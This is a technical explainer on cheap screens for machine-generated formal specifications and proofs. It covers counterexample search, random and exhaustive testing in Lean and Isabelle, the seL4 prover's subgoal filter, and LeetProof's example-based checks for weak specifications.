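# Screening machine-generated formal proofs and specifications before verification

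## What a verifier checks and what a cheap screen can add

Formal verification uses machine-checked proof to show that a program does what it should or that a mathematical statement is true. For programs, it starts from a formal specification, a precise logical statement of what the program must do. Most specifications have a precondition, which limits the inputs the program has to handle, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of the output. A verifier is a program that checks whether a proof establishes a given formal statement or whether a program satisfies one.

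People used to write the specification, the program and the proof themselves, slowly enough for someone to read all of it. AI systems now produce all three from a description in ordinary language. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) calls this task certified program synthesis, or "vericoding". A verifier can keep up with the output when human readers can't, but it only checks the proof against the statement. Other problems can be caught by a screen, which is a check that takes little compute and can reject a claim, but does not in general prove the claims it lets through.

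### Proof assistants and solver-backed verifiers

Verifiers come in two broad families. In an interactive proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, a person or an AI system builds the proof step by step. The assistant's core, called the kernel, makes the final check on whether the proof is valid. Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, and one of the project's aims was a kernel small enough for others to write their own version. The rest of the code may be large and full of bugs. Lean's proof-writing commands, called tactics, each produce a piece of proof that the kernel then checks, so a broken tactic can waste time but cannot by itself get a false theorem accepted. Isabelle works the same way. Blanchette, Bulwahn and Nipkow, in *Automatic Proof and Disproof in Isabelle/HOL*, describe how Isabelle calls outside theorem provers and then normally reconstructs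 the proofs they find inside its own kernel.

The other family, which includes Dafny and Verus, relies on an automatic solver. The programmer writes preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants (facts that hold on every pass through a loop) next to the code, and the solver tries to prove that the code respects them. Dafny uses a solver called Z3. When a proof fails, either the code and the specification disagree, or they agree and the solver could not prove it. Telling these cases apart can be difficult, according to Dafny's tutorial.

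The same tutorial supplies a specification short enough to carry through the rest of this discussion. It concerns a method that should return the absolute value of an integer:

```
method Abs(x: int) returns (y: int)
  ensures 0 <= y
```

The word `ensures` introduces the postcondition, which here is that the result is never negative. There is no precondition, because every integer has an absolute value. The obvious body returns −x when x is negative and x otherwise, and Dafny proves that this body meets the postcondition.

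### Four faults

Suppose an AI system hands over a specification, a program and a proof. At least four different things can be wrong.

The claim may be false. If the postcondition for Abs were `0 < y`, the obvious body would violate it at x = 0, so no valid proof could exist and a correct verifier would never accept one. The same is true of a specification so strong that no program can satisfy it. Verifiers are meant to catch this fault, but in practice the prover searches for a proof and eventually gives up, often without indicating that none exists.

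A claim can be true without being the one anybody wanted. For example, a contract might say that Abs returns x for non-negative x and 0 for everything else. It allows exactly one output for each input, a program that meets it is easy to write, and Dafny will prove that program correct, even though it doesn't compute the absolute value. Autoformalisation, the machine translation of informal theorems into a formal language, has the same problem. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and even the strictest procedure it recommends assumes that somebody has stated the theorem correctly.

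Some unintended statements are trivially true. In *FVSpec*, Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn tests of real Python code into Lean theorems. When an agent could not determine a function's return type, it used a type that has only one value. The resulting theorem about a sorting function stated that the function returns that value, which is true of any function with that return type. A simple text-pattern search removes these theorems and counts as a screen in the sense used here.

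A third possibility is a weak specification, which permits more than one output for some valid input where only one is intended, so wrong programs can pass alongside right ones. The short contract for Abs, whose only postcondition is `0 <= y`, is an example. Dafny still accepts the method if its body is replaced by `y := 0`, since zero is not negative. A weak specification also affects callers, because Dafny verifies a call to a method using only the method's contract. From `0 <= y` alone, it cannot prove that Abs(3) equals 3, even when the body is right. Requiring both that y is non-negative and that y equals x or −x fixes the contract, because each input then has only one permitted output.

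A vacuous specification, which a program meets trivially, is worse still. In one of the tutorial's exercises, the contract for Abs is complete but the body is changed to `y := x + 1`, and the reader must find a precondition that makes the proof go through. For non-negative x, the contract requires x + 1 = x, which is impossible. For negative x, it requires x + 1 = −x, so x = −1/2, which is not an integer. The only preconditions that work are therefore ones that no integer satisfies. With such a precondition, Dafny verifies the method, but nobody can ever call it. Similar defects also occur in benchmarks. Feng and colleagues found that roughly 10% of the reference specifications in VERINA and CLEVER, two benchmarks for verified programming in Lean, either constrain the output too little or express the intended property incorrectly.

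Finally, the checker may have a bug and accept something that is not a proof, as happened when Lean accepted a disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026. A faulty checker is poorly suited to finding its own bugs, so it is better to use a second checker that was written independently. For high-risk cases, the Lean Language Reference recommends a tool that can run a proof through both the official kernel and an outside one written in another programming language, though a bug could still affect both. It also groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with code written to mislead the user, and so holds them to a stricter standard than the honest mistakes of human authors.

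A correct verifier rejects false claims but lets through unintended statements and weak specifications. Screening for false claims only saves time, since the verifier would reject them anyway. For unintended statements and weak specifications, a screen may be the only mechanical check that can catch the error before it reaches the user.

### One counterexample against many successes

Most formal claims are universal, meaning that the postcondition holds for every input that meets the precondition. A counterexample is a concrete input, structure or run on which the claim is false, and one is enough to refute it. It is a good witness, which is a concrete object that settles whether a claim is true or false, because anyone can check it by calculation without trusting the tool that found it. A success on one input doesn't prove a universal claim, and even a long run of successes can precede a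 failure. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards holds for the first forty values, n = 0 to n = 39. It fails at n = 40, where the expression equals 40 × 41 + 41, or 41 × 41.

The scope of a counterexample search is the limit on the size of the cases it checks. A search that covers every case in its scope without finding a counterexample proves that none exists up to that size, but larger ones may exist. Torlak's lecture *Bounded Verification* (2018) describes this tradeoff as "sound counterexamples but no proof". Its example is a routine that reverses a linked list, a chain of nodes in which each points to the next. The routine works on two nodes, but on three it leaves the old first node pointing at the new first node, so the list forms a ring. A search therefore needs a scope of at least three nodes to find the bug.

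The same method can detect a weak specification if we state the property it should have as a universal claim. For Abs, the claim is that each input has only one permitted output. Input 3 refutes it, because `0 <= y` permits both 3 and 0. An unintended statement is harder to detect because the formal text doesn't show what the user meant. The check needs outside information, such as an example with a known answer. For instance, the contract that specifies 0 for negative numbers fails when checked against the example that the absolute value of −5 is 5.

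### What a hundred random tests can miss

When there are too many inputs to enumerate, a tool can sample them. Property-based testing checks a stated property on many generated inputs and reports any that violate it. Dougherty and colleagues call it a close sibling of formal verification because the engineer writes the same sort of property for both, for instance that a sorting function returns its input in order with nothing added or lost. Formal verification proves the property, while property-based testing only tries it on the generated inputs.

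How much a clean run is worth depends on how common the failures are. Let p be the share of sampled inputs on which the property fails; Yoo, in *Random Testing*, calls this the failure rate when every input is equally likely. One random test misses the defect with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent the probabilities multiply, so N tests all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^N.

The chance that 100 tests all miss a defect affecting 1% of inputs is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For a defect affecting 0.1% of inputs, it is about 90%. Passing 100 tests is therefore decent evidence against errors that affect many inputs, but almost no evidence against rare ones. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5% takes about 300 tests for the 1% defect and about 3,000 for the 0.1% defect.

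These figures depend on where the samples come from, because p is a property of both the defect and the generator. A defect that lies wholly outside the sampled range has p = 0, so the formula gives 1^N, a certain miss for any N. For the prime-number claim, if a tester draws n at random from 0 to 39, even a billion tests will all pass. Widening the range to 0 to 99, with no other change, adds 14 values for which the expression is composite, and the chance that 100 tests miss all of them is about three in ten million.

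In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) describe a random test as a sample of a program's behaviour, so its significance depends on whether the sample is representative. They also observe that tests which imitate ordinary use may seldom trigger a failure, while tests aimed at strange inputs find failures but reveal little about daily reliability. A screen should use strange inputs because its job is to reject, and a low estimated failure rate in everyday use does not establish a claim about every input.

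A poor test generator can hide even an obvious error. Blanchette and colleagues give an example from Isabelle, a conjecture about joining two lists, xs and ys. It should state that the positions after the end of xs hold the elements of ys, but a typo puts xs on both sides. Two one-element lists with different contents refute it, and a search through all small cases finds them immediately. Random testing typically misses them, even after hundreds of attempts, because a randomly chosen position nearly always falls beyond the end of the list. Preconditions cause similar trouble. If a property concerns two lists of equal length and the generator chooses the lengths freely, most tests never reach the property, and they should not count towards N. For such reasons, the Isabelle developers made exhaustive search through small cases the default in their testing tool.

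### When a screen pays

Blanchette and colleagues report that both novices and experts lose hours or days trying to prove false statements, and that the proof is often easy once they have found and corrected the error. Isabelle can search for counterexamples to each new conjecture for a few seconds, and compiled code lets it try millions of cases in that time. AI systems waste proof search on false statements. In tests by Dougherty and colleagues, three recent models proved on average 49% of the problems graded hard, and a failed attempt does not show whether the theorem was false or just difficult.

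The trade can be written down. Let b be the share of incoming claims that are false, d the share of those that the screen rejects, and V the effort a prover would otherwise spend on each. The screen then saves b·d·V per claim on average. Against this stand its running cost c and its false rejections. If it turns away a share f of the sound claims, at a loss of L each time, the screen pays when

c + (1 − b)·f·L < b·d·V.

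Suppose that one claim in ten is false, a proof attempt takes an hour, and a five-second search screens out half of the false claims. The screen then saves an average of three minutes of proof time per claim. If it also rejects 1% of the sound claims, and each such mistake wastes an hour, the average saving falls by about half a minute. Once it rejects more than roughly 5% of the sound claims, it wastes more time than it saves. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a screen's running time will often matter less than how often its rejections are wrong.

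A genuine counterexample to the exact statement can never produce a false rejection. False rejections happen when what the screen runs differs from the statement. For example, a model that stores integers in a few bits can overflow where true integers would not, and a tester who writes down the wrong expected answer will reject a correct specification. Böhme and Paul point out in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* that systematic methods must also spend time analysing the specification or the code first, which random testing does not, so a method that catches more errors per test need not catch more per minute.

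For weak and unintended specifications, V has to be redefined as the loss caused by a false accept, because the proof succeeds and a wrong claim passes every check. That loss may be far greater than an hour of computing, which can justify a slower screen.

### The small scope hypothesis

The small scope hypothesis is the reason to expect exhaustive search within a small scope to be useful. Daniel Jackson of MIT named it in connection with Alloy, his language and tool for describing software designs in logic and searching them for flaws. The hypothesis, as Jackson states it in *Alloy*, is that most bugs have small counterexamples, so a tool that tries every small case is likely to find any given bug. The user sets the scope, which limits the number of objects of each type. In a network design, a scope of 5 means at most five nodes, five packets, and so on.

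Even a small scope can contain a huge number of states. A single relation among five objects can hold or fail for each of 25 pairs, which gives 2^25, or about 33 million, possibilities. A very small design with five such relations has around 10^37 states. Alloy translates the problem for a solver that can rule out huge numbers of states without checking each one, but the number of states grows so quickly that scopes still stay small in practice. A discussion on the Alloy forum, *Larger scope to make sure?*, quotes an older recommendation of three to five objects of each type, with the caution that a counterexample beyond that is "highly unlikely (but not impossible)". For designs that change over time, the default is ten steps.

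The hypothesis is an empirical claim about the mistakes that people and machines tend to make, not a theorem, and course notes from the University of Washington label it "unproven". Jackson cites case studies in which a small scope would have been enough to find every bug the analysts discovered. These cases support the hypothesis, but the analyses would probably have missed bugs that appear only at large sizes. The claim about n² + n + 41 is a mild example of this problem, and some false claims in mathematics have a first counterexample far too large for any search to reach.

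Momtahan's *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy* sketches a theorem that gives certain restricted kinds of formula a threshold scope. If such a formula has no counterexample at that scope, it has none at any size. A complete search at the threshold that finds no counterexample therefore proves the formula, and the user no longer needs the small scope hypothesis.

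## Discarding false subgoals in AI proofs about the seL4 kernel

A counterexample search can also run in the middle of a proof attempt, on claims that no person wrote. *Stepwise* (He, Li et al., 2026) describes a prover that does this. The prover works on seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers proved in Isabelle that its C code meets its specification. The original proof took about 20 person-years and runs to more than 100,000 lines, for roughly 10,000 lines of C.

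Some of the theorems are about capabilities, the tokens through which a program gets access to kernel objects. One such theorem is that if memory contains no dangling pointers (references to objects that do not exist), it still contains none after the kernel swaps two valid capabilities. The human-written proof has three steps. He et al. gave this theorem to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, two general-purpose language models from late 2025. Neither found a valid proof, even after several rounds of error messages from Isabelle.

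### The search loop

The prover builds a tree of proof states with the theorem at its root. Each state lists the subgoals still open and the assumptions available for each. In each round, the prover takes up to five of its most promising states, and a small language model proposes 128 next steps for each one. He et al. trained the model on about 182,000 pairs of proof states and next steps from the existing seL4 proofs. The model's only input is the current state.

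Isabelle then runs every proposed step, and a repair routine tries to fix those it rejects. If a step names a lemma that does not exist, the routine substitutes the lemmas with the most similar names from 128 facts that Isabelle retrieves as relevant to the subgoal. If the tactic is the problem, the routine tries the same lemmas with the 12 most common tactics.

Each step that runs produces a new state. If the state has no open subgoals, the proof is finished. Otherwise the prover checks whether it duplicates another state and runs two of Isabelle's counterexample tools on it, Quickcheck and Nitpick. A duplicate or a counterexample is enough for the prover to discard the state. Each remaining state gets a score, which is the average log probability of the L steps that led to it:

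score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L,

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first step, and so on. The prover expands the highest-scoring states next. Every extra step adds a negative number to the sum, so without the division by L the search would be biased against long proofs.

If the search fails, the prover passes its 16 best states to Sledgehammer, which calls external automatic provers and has a limit of 60 seconds. He and colleagues set a limit of 120 minutes for all the methods they compare, but give no separate limit for the counterexample search.

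A true theorem can produce false subgoals because Isabelle only requires that the new subgoals, if proved, would prove the old goal. For example, to prove that every integer is even or odd, it is enough to prove that every integer is even. Isabelle allows this step, but the new subgoal fails at 1, and any further work on it is wasted. The counterexample refutes only that subgoal, so another branch of the search tree may still prove the theorem.

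### What the filter adds

He and colleagues tested the prover on three sets of seL4 theorems held out of the training data, including one from parts of the project that the model had never seen. Using a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover found 2,167 proofs, which they report as 77.6% of the theorems that are still valid. They also count 692 unsolved theorems, which would put the rate nearer 76%. Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3%. Two earlier language-model systems, FVEL and Selene, proved 7.8% and 5.6%, though Selene used GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

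A second experiment tested which components matter, using 200 randomly sampled theorems. DeepSeek v3.2, a general-purpose model without seL4 training, proved 5.5% by itself and 12.5% with tree search. Adding similar proof steps and relevant lemmas from the library raised this to 33.0%, and adding Sledgehammer raised it to 52.0%. The full prover, with its specially trained model, proved 70.0%. The experiment did not include the full prover without its counterexample filter, so the results cannot isolate the filter's contribution.

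The direct evidence on the filter is modest. The filter found an average of 1.3 counterexamples per theorem, or 11.1 in the searches that found any, which implies that only about 12% of searches found one. He and colleagues conclude that the filter helps avoid unproductive work but "does not directly increase the overall success rate".

The filter looks much stronger in the paper's worked example, a theorem about when the sum of two signed machine words equals the sum of the numbers they represent. The model proposed 8,445 steps. Of these, 44.2% led to duplicate states, and 52.3% of the remaining states had counterexamples, so the prover had to consider only about 27% of the original number. This case must be exceptional, because the average was 1.3 counterexamples per theorem.

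Part of the reason may be that Isabelle rejects most bad steps before the filter runs. In one test set, the model made 7.77 million attempts on the 241 theorems that the prover failed to prove, about 32,000 per theorem. Isabelle rejected 69.8% of these attempts with an error, most often because the step named something that does not exist. The filter can only act on the rest. Even when it removes a branch that cannot succeed, the prover gains a theorem only if it uses the saved time on a branch that succeeds before the budget runs out.

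The filter may be more useful for finding faults in the benchmark. In 23 of those 241 failures, Quickcheck found a counterexample during the search. He and colleagues suggest that these theorems cannot be proved as extracted, typically because the extraction from the seL4 files dropped an assumption. They may well be right, but a counterexample deep in the tree could also come from a bad step, as in the example about even integers. A counterexample shows that the theorem itself is false only if it refutes the root.

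### Random tests and shrinking

The number of false subgoals the filter catches depends on how the two tools search. Isabelle's Quickcheck is named after *QuickCheck*, a lightweight random testing tool for Haskell that Claessen and Hughes (2000) introduced. The Haskell tool tests a property on 100 random inputs. If the property has a hypothesis, the tool discards inputs that violate it and draws new ones, up to 1,000 in total. It starts with small inputs and gradually makes them larger, which improves the chance of finding a small counterexample if there is one. Isabelle's version searches small cases exhaustively by default, although He et al. describe it as random testing too.

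Lean has a similar tool called Plausible. The first example in Reservoir's *Plausible*, its page in Lean's package registry, is the claim that two arrays of natural numbers are equal whenever they have the same size:

```
xs.size = ys.size → xs = ys
```

Plausible tests the claim that arrays of the same size are equal by drawing pairs of arrays. If the sizes differ, the claim holds trivially, so Plausible discards the pair and draws another. Otherwise, it compares the contents. Two empty arrays pass, but xs = [0] and ys = [1] both have size 1 and are not equal, so Plausible prints them as a counterexample.

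The first counterexample that a random tester finds is often larger than necessary. The tester can then shrink it by trying smaller versions and keeping any that still violate the claim. *Plausible.Tactic*, the tool's documentation, gives the example claim that if a list contains a number below 3, all its numbers are below 5, and shows two counterexamples, [1, 28] and [0, 5]. A tester that starts from [1, 28] can lower the 1 to 0 and the 28 to 5, but no further. The claim holds for the list if the 5 is lowered to 4 or removed, and the list no longer satisfies the hypothesis if the 0 is removed.

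In the array example, Plausible reports zero shrinks because [0] and [1] are already as small as a counterexample can be. But the counterexample it reports isn't always minimal. For the claim that every even number is below 100, the documentation shows Plausible reporting 258, although 100 is the smallest counterexample.

Plausible prints "Success" after 100 inputs have satisfied the hypotheses and passed the test. The tactic then closes the goal without proving it, as Lean's `admit` command does, even though 100 tests can easily miss a rare defect.

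Plausible reports an error both when it finds a counterexample and when it gives up. A system that uses it to screen subgoals or whole specifications has to distinguish the two cases. If it treats every error as a refutation, it will reject true claims because their hypotheses are hard to satisfy.

### Hypotheses that few inputs satisfy

Claessen and Hughes show that discarding test cases that fail a property's precondition can work badly. Their example is the property that inserting an element into an ordered list leaves the list ordered. In one run, their tool ran only 64 tests before it reached its limit of 1,000 candidates. In another, it completed all 100 tests, but 49 of the lists were empty and 32 had one element. An insertion function that works only for lists of at most one element would pass those 81 tests.

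Long lists are rarely in order by chance. A list of k different elements in random order is sorted with probability 1/k!, which is 1/2 for two elements, 1/120 for five and about one in 3.6 million for ten. The hypotheses of seL4 theorems can be much harder to meet. For a random memory to have no dangling pointers, every pointer must point to an existing object, which almost never happens by chance when there are more than a few pointers. This may be one reason why the prover's filter found so few counterexamples, although He and colleagues do not examine the cause.

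A tester can construct inputs that satisfy a hypothesis instead of discarding those that don't. In an example on Reservoir's page for Plausible, pairs of numbers x and y must satisfy x ≤ y. The generator draws x and a gap d, then returns x and x + d, so every pair meets the condition. The shrinking step also works on x and d, so the pairs it produces still satisfy x ≤ y. But somebody has to write a generator like this for each new hypothesis, which is impractical when an AI prover creates thousands of subgoals.

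Goldstein, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Constrained Random Generators*, automate this with a Lean library called Palamedes. Given a hypothesis φ, it looks for a generator g such that, for every value a,

a ∈ ⟦g⟧ if and only if φ(a),

where ⟦g⟧ is the set of values that g can produce. The generator must therefore be able to produce every admissible input and nothing else. Palamedes finds it by searching for a proof that such a generator exists. Suppose that the hypothesis is "a = 1 or a = 2". The rule for "or" splits the problem in two, and a constant generator solves each part. The result is a generator that picks 1 or 2. Lean's kernel checks the finished proof, so a bug in the search cannot produce a generator with the wrong set of values.

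Recursive hypotheses are harder. Goldstein and colleagues use the example of a binary search tree, in which all values to the left of a node are smaller than the node's value and all values to the right are larger. A program can check this from the top down by tracking the allowed range, lo to hi. Palamedes turns such a check into a generator that builds the tree in the same order. It picks a value x in the range, then builds the left subtree from values between lo and x − 1 and the right subtree from values between x + 1 and hi.

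Goldstein and colleagues evaluated Palamedes on 32 problems from earlier research. On problems such as the search tree, it was orders of magnitude faster than Cobb, an earlier tool for the same task. Palamedes was slower than QuickChick, a tool for the proof assistant Rocq, but QuickChick requires more work on the specification.

Palamedes guarantees the right set of values, but it doesn't tune how often each one comes up. The handwritten search tree generator that Goldstein and colleagues use as their model chooses at each point whether to stop or add a node. If that choice is a fair coin toss, half of the trees are empty, and at least another eighth have only one node (one toss to add the node and one on each side to stop). At least 62% of the tests would then use trees with at most one node, which is not much better than the 81% that Claessen and Hughes got for lists by discarding. Goldstein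 and colleagues leave the tuning to a separate step, which other researchers are working on.

### Small finite models

Nitpick, the prover's other counterexample tool, uses a satisfiability solver rather than generating inputs one at a time. It fixes a small size for each type and translates the negation of the claim into a formula over true-or-false variables, using Kodkod, the engine that Alloy also uses. The solver then looks for values that make this formula true, which amount to a counterexample. The formula includes the hypotheses, so the solver can use them from the start.

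A solver can refute the false claim that every symmetric relation is transitive with a counterexample of two objects. A relation is symmetric if, whenever x is related to y, y is also related to x. It is transitive if, whenever x is related to y and y to z, x is also related to z. With a single object a, the only variable is r_aa, which is true if a is related to itself, and neither value gives a counterexample. With two objects a and b, the variables are r_aa, r_ab, r_ba and r_bb. Symmetry requires r_ab = r_ba. The solver can set both to true and r_aa to false. Then a is related to b and b to a, but a is not related to itself, which violates transitivity.

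This approach also works on many statements that a tester can't run. When Blanchette announced the first stable version of Nitpick, he described it as designed for "non-executable formulas", in contrast to Quickcheck. Plausible likewise needs a procedure that decides each basic part of a claim. Claessen and Hughes give an example where the obvious procedure never finishes because it compares two infinite lists. They instead compare the first n elements for any n, but a prover can't count on finding such a reformulation for every subgoal.

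One seL4 theorem states that an arbitrary property P of the kernel's state still holds after the kernel handles a memory fault. A tester cannot run a claim about every possible P, but over a small finite set of states, P can be treated as another list of true-or-false variables. *Theory Manual_Nits* (Blanchette, 2009) includes a simple case, the claim that any two propositions P and Q are equivalent. An automatic proof step splits the claim into two subgoals, one for each direction, and Nitpick is expected to refute both. The filter in the seL4 prover also refutes false subgoals, but on a larger scale.

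Fixing the size of a type can hide a counterexample. For example, joining two lists in either order gives the same result if the element type has only one value, because only the total length matters. With two values the claim fails, since [a] followed by [b] differs from [b] followed by [a]. Random testers have a similar problem because they must choose a concrete type before generating test values. Claessen and Hughes point out that addition is associative for Haskell's integers but not for its floating-point numbers, so a property can pass on one type and fail on the other.

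Infinite types are harder to handle because a finite model can contain only some of their values, such as the natural numbers from 0 to 3. If we treat that model as complete, the true claim that every number has a larger one fails at 3, but this counterexample is spurious because it exists only because the model leaves out 4. Nitpick therefore treats values outside the model as unknown and labels a counterexample as potentially spurious if it may depend on them. Conversely, some false claims of existence can't be refuted by trying cases, whether with random tests or a finite model. For example, refuting the claim that some natural number has a square equal to 2 requires a proof that rules out every number.

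The search algorithm He and colleagues published discards a state whenever the check detects a counterexample, whether genuine or potentially spurious. A spurious counterexample would make the prover abandon a branch that might have led to a proof. This might keep it from proving a true theorem, but couldn't make it accept a false one.

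## Testing AI-written Lean specifications against examples

The seL4 prover works on theorems that people wrote. In LeetProof, Feng and colleagues' system, a model also writes the formal specification, and the system tests it on worked examples before work on the program starts.

LeetProof takes a programming task in ordinary language and writes a specification, then a program with its loop invariants, then a proof, all in Lean. In their experiments, Feng and colleagues allowed up to $5 per problem for the program and the proof, and that money is wasted if no program can meet the specification.

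### Three checks on each example

A language model drafts the specification along with about ten test cases, each consisting of an input and the expected output. Some come from the task description, and the model makes up the rest. Lean checks that the draft is well formed, and a language model reviews it for common mistakes. LeetProof then runs three checks on each test case. If ψ is the precondition, φ the postcondition, i the input and ô the expected output, the checks are:

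- Precondition check: ψ(i) holds.
- Postcondition check: φ(i, ô) holds.
- Uniqueness check: φ(i, o) fails for every output o other than ô.

The uniqueness check tests a universal claim, so LeetProof uses Plausible, Lean's random tester, to search for an output that refutes it. When a check fails, the model gets the counterexample and revises its draft. The test case may also be wrong, since the model wrote most of the test cases too.

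One of Feng and colleagues' examples, from the programming exercise website LeetCode, is to decide whether an array is a sorted array rotated by zero or more positions. The model's specification counts "drops", positions where the next element is smaller, treating the first element as the one after the last. A sorted and rotated array has at most one drop. For instance, [3, 4, 5, 1, 2] qualifies, and its only drop is from 5 to 1. The array [2, 1, 3] does not qualify because it has two drops, from 2 to 1 and from 3 back to 2.

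The draft postcondition was

```
result = true → rotSortedProp nums
```

where `rotSortedProp nums` states that the array has at most one drop. The test case was the array [1, 2, 3] with the expected output true. It passed the precondition check, because the draft required more than one element and the array has three. It passed the postcondition check too, since the only drop is from 3 back to 1. The uniqueness check then tried the output false. An implication with a false hypothesis is true, so the postcondition accepted false as well. A program that returns false for every array would meet this specification, and Lean would accept the proof. Replacing the one-way implication with "if and only if" fixes it.

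The same faulty postcondition accepts false and rejects true, so it passes on [2, 1, 3], where the expected output is false. Only a test that expects true exposes the fault. The draft's precondition is also faulty because it excludes arrays with fewer than two elements. A test on [1, 2, 3] can't reveal this, but a test on [7] would fail the precondition check. The final specification doesn't have this restriction.

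### Searching for other outputs

When the output is true or false, each input has only one wrong output, so the uniqueness check can cover every case for that input. Numbers and lists have too many possible wrong outputs to try them all, so LeetProof first tries random outputs and then small changes to the expected output, because the wrong outputs that a weak specification permits often resemble the right one. It adds a small amount to a number or changes its sign, and it changes, removes or inserts an element in a list.

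In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) present 12,504 formal specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, many of them machine translations. They inspected a random sample of the translations and found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy, either because the translation had lost a condition or because the original human-written specification was incomplete. Testing against examples is meant to catch specifications like these.

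For example, suppose a task asks for a sorted copy of a list without duplicates. The postcondition requires the output to be strictly increasing and to contain only elements from the input, but it doesn't require every input element to appear. A program that always returns the empty list would satisfy it. For the input [3, 1, 3], the expected output is [1, 3]. Removing one element from that output gives [1] or [3], and the postcondition accepts both, so the uniqueness check fails almost immediately. The postcondition check alone would miss the error because the specification also accepts [1, 3].

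Other weak specifications are harder to catch this way. If a specification for sorting requires the right elements but not the right order, it accepts [2, 1, 3] when the correct answer is [1, 2, 3]. The small changes to lists that Feng and colleagues describe don't include simply reordering the elements, so the tool has to find such an output by random sampling.

The uniqueness check also assumes that each input has a single right answer. If the task is to find a position of 4 in [1, 4, 4, 6], two answers are right, and the check would reject a correct specification. Feng and colleagues accept this limit because many LeetCode-style exercises have only one intended output. The check may still lead a model to add requirements that aren't in the task. In two of their cases, the generated specification was stricter than the task required, for example because it included a tie-breaking rule.

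### A weak specification that passes

Suppose that a task asks for the exact number of ways to do something, and the postcondition is

result mod 1,000,003 = count mod 1,000,003.

If a specification fixes the answer only up to multiples of 1,000,003, then for a test case whose expected output is 3, it also accepts 1,000,006, 2,000,009 and so on. If the tester draws only small numbers and changes the 3 only by small amounts, it never tries any of these wrong outputs, so every check passes and the tester falsely accepts the specification.

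A program that returns the count modulo 1,000,003 meets this specification. It gives the right answer whenever the count is below 1,000,003, so the program also passes tests on small examples. But when the count is 2,500,000, it returns 499,994.

Drawing larger numbers hardly helps. Only about one in a million of the whole numbers up to ten billion satisfies the postcondition, so about one in 10,000 runs of 100 random draws would find a second accepted output. Reaching a 95% chance would take about three million draws. It takes far less computation to add each constant in the postcondition to the expected output and test the sum. The first such sum, 3 + 1,000,003, exposes the error.

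### Results on VERINA and CLEVER

VERINA pairs 189 task descriptions with specifications that people wrote and checked. Feng and colleagues generated specifications for 188 of the tasks and compared them with VERINA's. They counted two specifications as equivalent if their preconditions agree and their postconditions agree on every input that meets the preconditions. They used an AI prover, Aristotle, to search for Lean proofs of equivalence, and compared the specifications by hand where it found none.

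| Outcome | Specifications |
|---|---|
| Proved equivalent to the reference | 150 |
| Reference at fault | 16 |
| Precondition differs but is acceptable | 14 |
| Task description ambiguous | 3 |
| Stricter than the task requires | 2 |
| Wrong | 3 |

Feng and colleagues report a semantic accuracy of 97.4%. This corresponds to the 183 of 188 specifications in the first four rows, although the paper gives the total as 169, apparently by mistake. Only 150 of these specifications, or about 80% of all 188, have a proof of equivalence. The researchers judged the other 33 to be correct.

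The accuracy figure covers the whole specification stage, and the tests contributed little to it. Seven faulty specifications got past the reviewing model, and the tests caught two of them. The three wrong specifications that remained were too strict in unusual cases. One, for example, applied an input limit to the output as well. All the model's test cases fell within these limits, so the postcondition check didn't detect the errors.

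The tests did better on the benchmarks' own specifications. Feng and colleagues ran the same three checks on the references in VERINA and CLEVER, using the benchmarks' own test cases and no language model. In one day on a laptop, they found 13 problems in VERINA and 18 in CLEVER (11.2% of its 161 tasks). The comparison with Aristotle raised VERINA's total to 16 of 189 (8.5%). Of the 34 problems, 28 are weak specifications, five are incorrect or possibly incorrect postconditions, and one is a bug in a reference program.

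A failed uniqueness check produces a specific output that the specification accepts, which anyone can compare with the task description. A person still has to make that comparison, because a second accepted output might be legitimate. Feng and colleagues reported their findings to the benchmarks' authors. VERINA's authors acknowledged and addressed 15 of the 16 problems and were still reviewing the last one. CLEVER's authors acknowledged all 18 but had not yet released fixes.

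The tests found 13 of the 16 known problems in VERINA. Their true detection rate could be lower, because the 16 exclude any defects that both the tests and Aristotle missed.

### Proving each test

A verifier can test a specification by trying to prove that the expected answer follows from it, instead of sampling outputs. Feng and colleagues credit this technique, called symbolic specification testing, to a 2024 paper by Shuvendu Lahiri. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) apply it in Dafny in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*. They give language models 110 ordinary programs with comments and tests, and the models add the contracts, loop invariants and other annotations that Dafny needs. The tests are assertions about the results of method calls, and Dafny can prove such an assertion only if the method's contract implies it.

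For example, binary search should return the position of x in a sorted array, or −1 if x is absent. A model might write a contract that requires only that, if the result is a valid position, the element there is x. For the array [1, 4, 4, 6] and x = 1, the result should be 0. The contract also permits 7, which isn't a valid position, so Dafny can't prove that the result is 0, and the test fails.

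This kind of proof covers every possible output, including very large ones. It would catch the error with 1,000,003, because a number that leaves a remainder of 3 need not equal 3. It can also handle tasks with several right answers. When x = 4, for example, the test asserts that the result is 1 or 2.

A contradictory contract would pass every assertion, because anything follows from a contradiction. LeetProof's postcondition check guards against this by requiring the specification to accept the expected output. In Faria and colleagues' workflow, Dafny must also verify the existing program, and no program that returns a result can meet a contradictory contract.

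A failed proof is as ambiguous here as elsewhere in Dafny, because Dafny may need a hint to prove even a true assertion. To prove that 10 is not prime, for example, it may need a hint that 10 is divisible by 2. In the dataset, 56% of programs need hints or other helper steps, many of them in the test code. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced annotations that Dafny accepted for 98.2% of the programs within eight rounds of repair. This suggests that the assertions seldom block a good contract for long. Because the figure counts successes, it doesn't measure how many bad contracts the assertions stop.

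In Lean, automatic solvers can handle a smaller share of these proofs. Feng and colleagues tried symbolic testing there and found that proving even simple tests took a lot of computation. They also tried replacing random tests with repeated proof attempts by an AI system, which took far more time and tokens. Their closest measured comparison is on VERINA, where the tests found the 13 problems in 9 minutes, while checking equivalence with Aristotle took about 8 hours. Unlike the tests, an equivalence proof covers all inputs and needs a reference specification. Still, the tests were about fifty times faster, which is a large advantage for a first screen.

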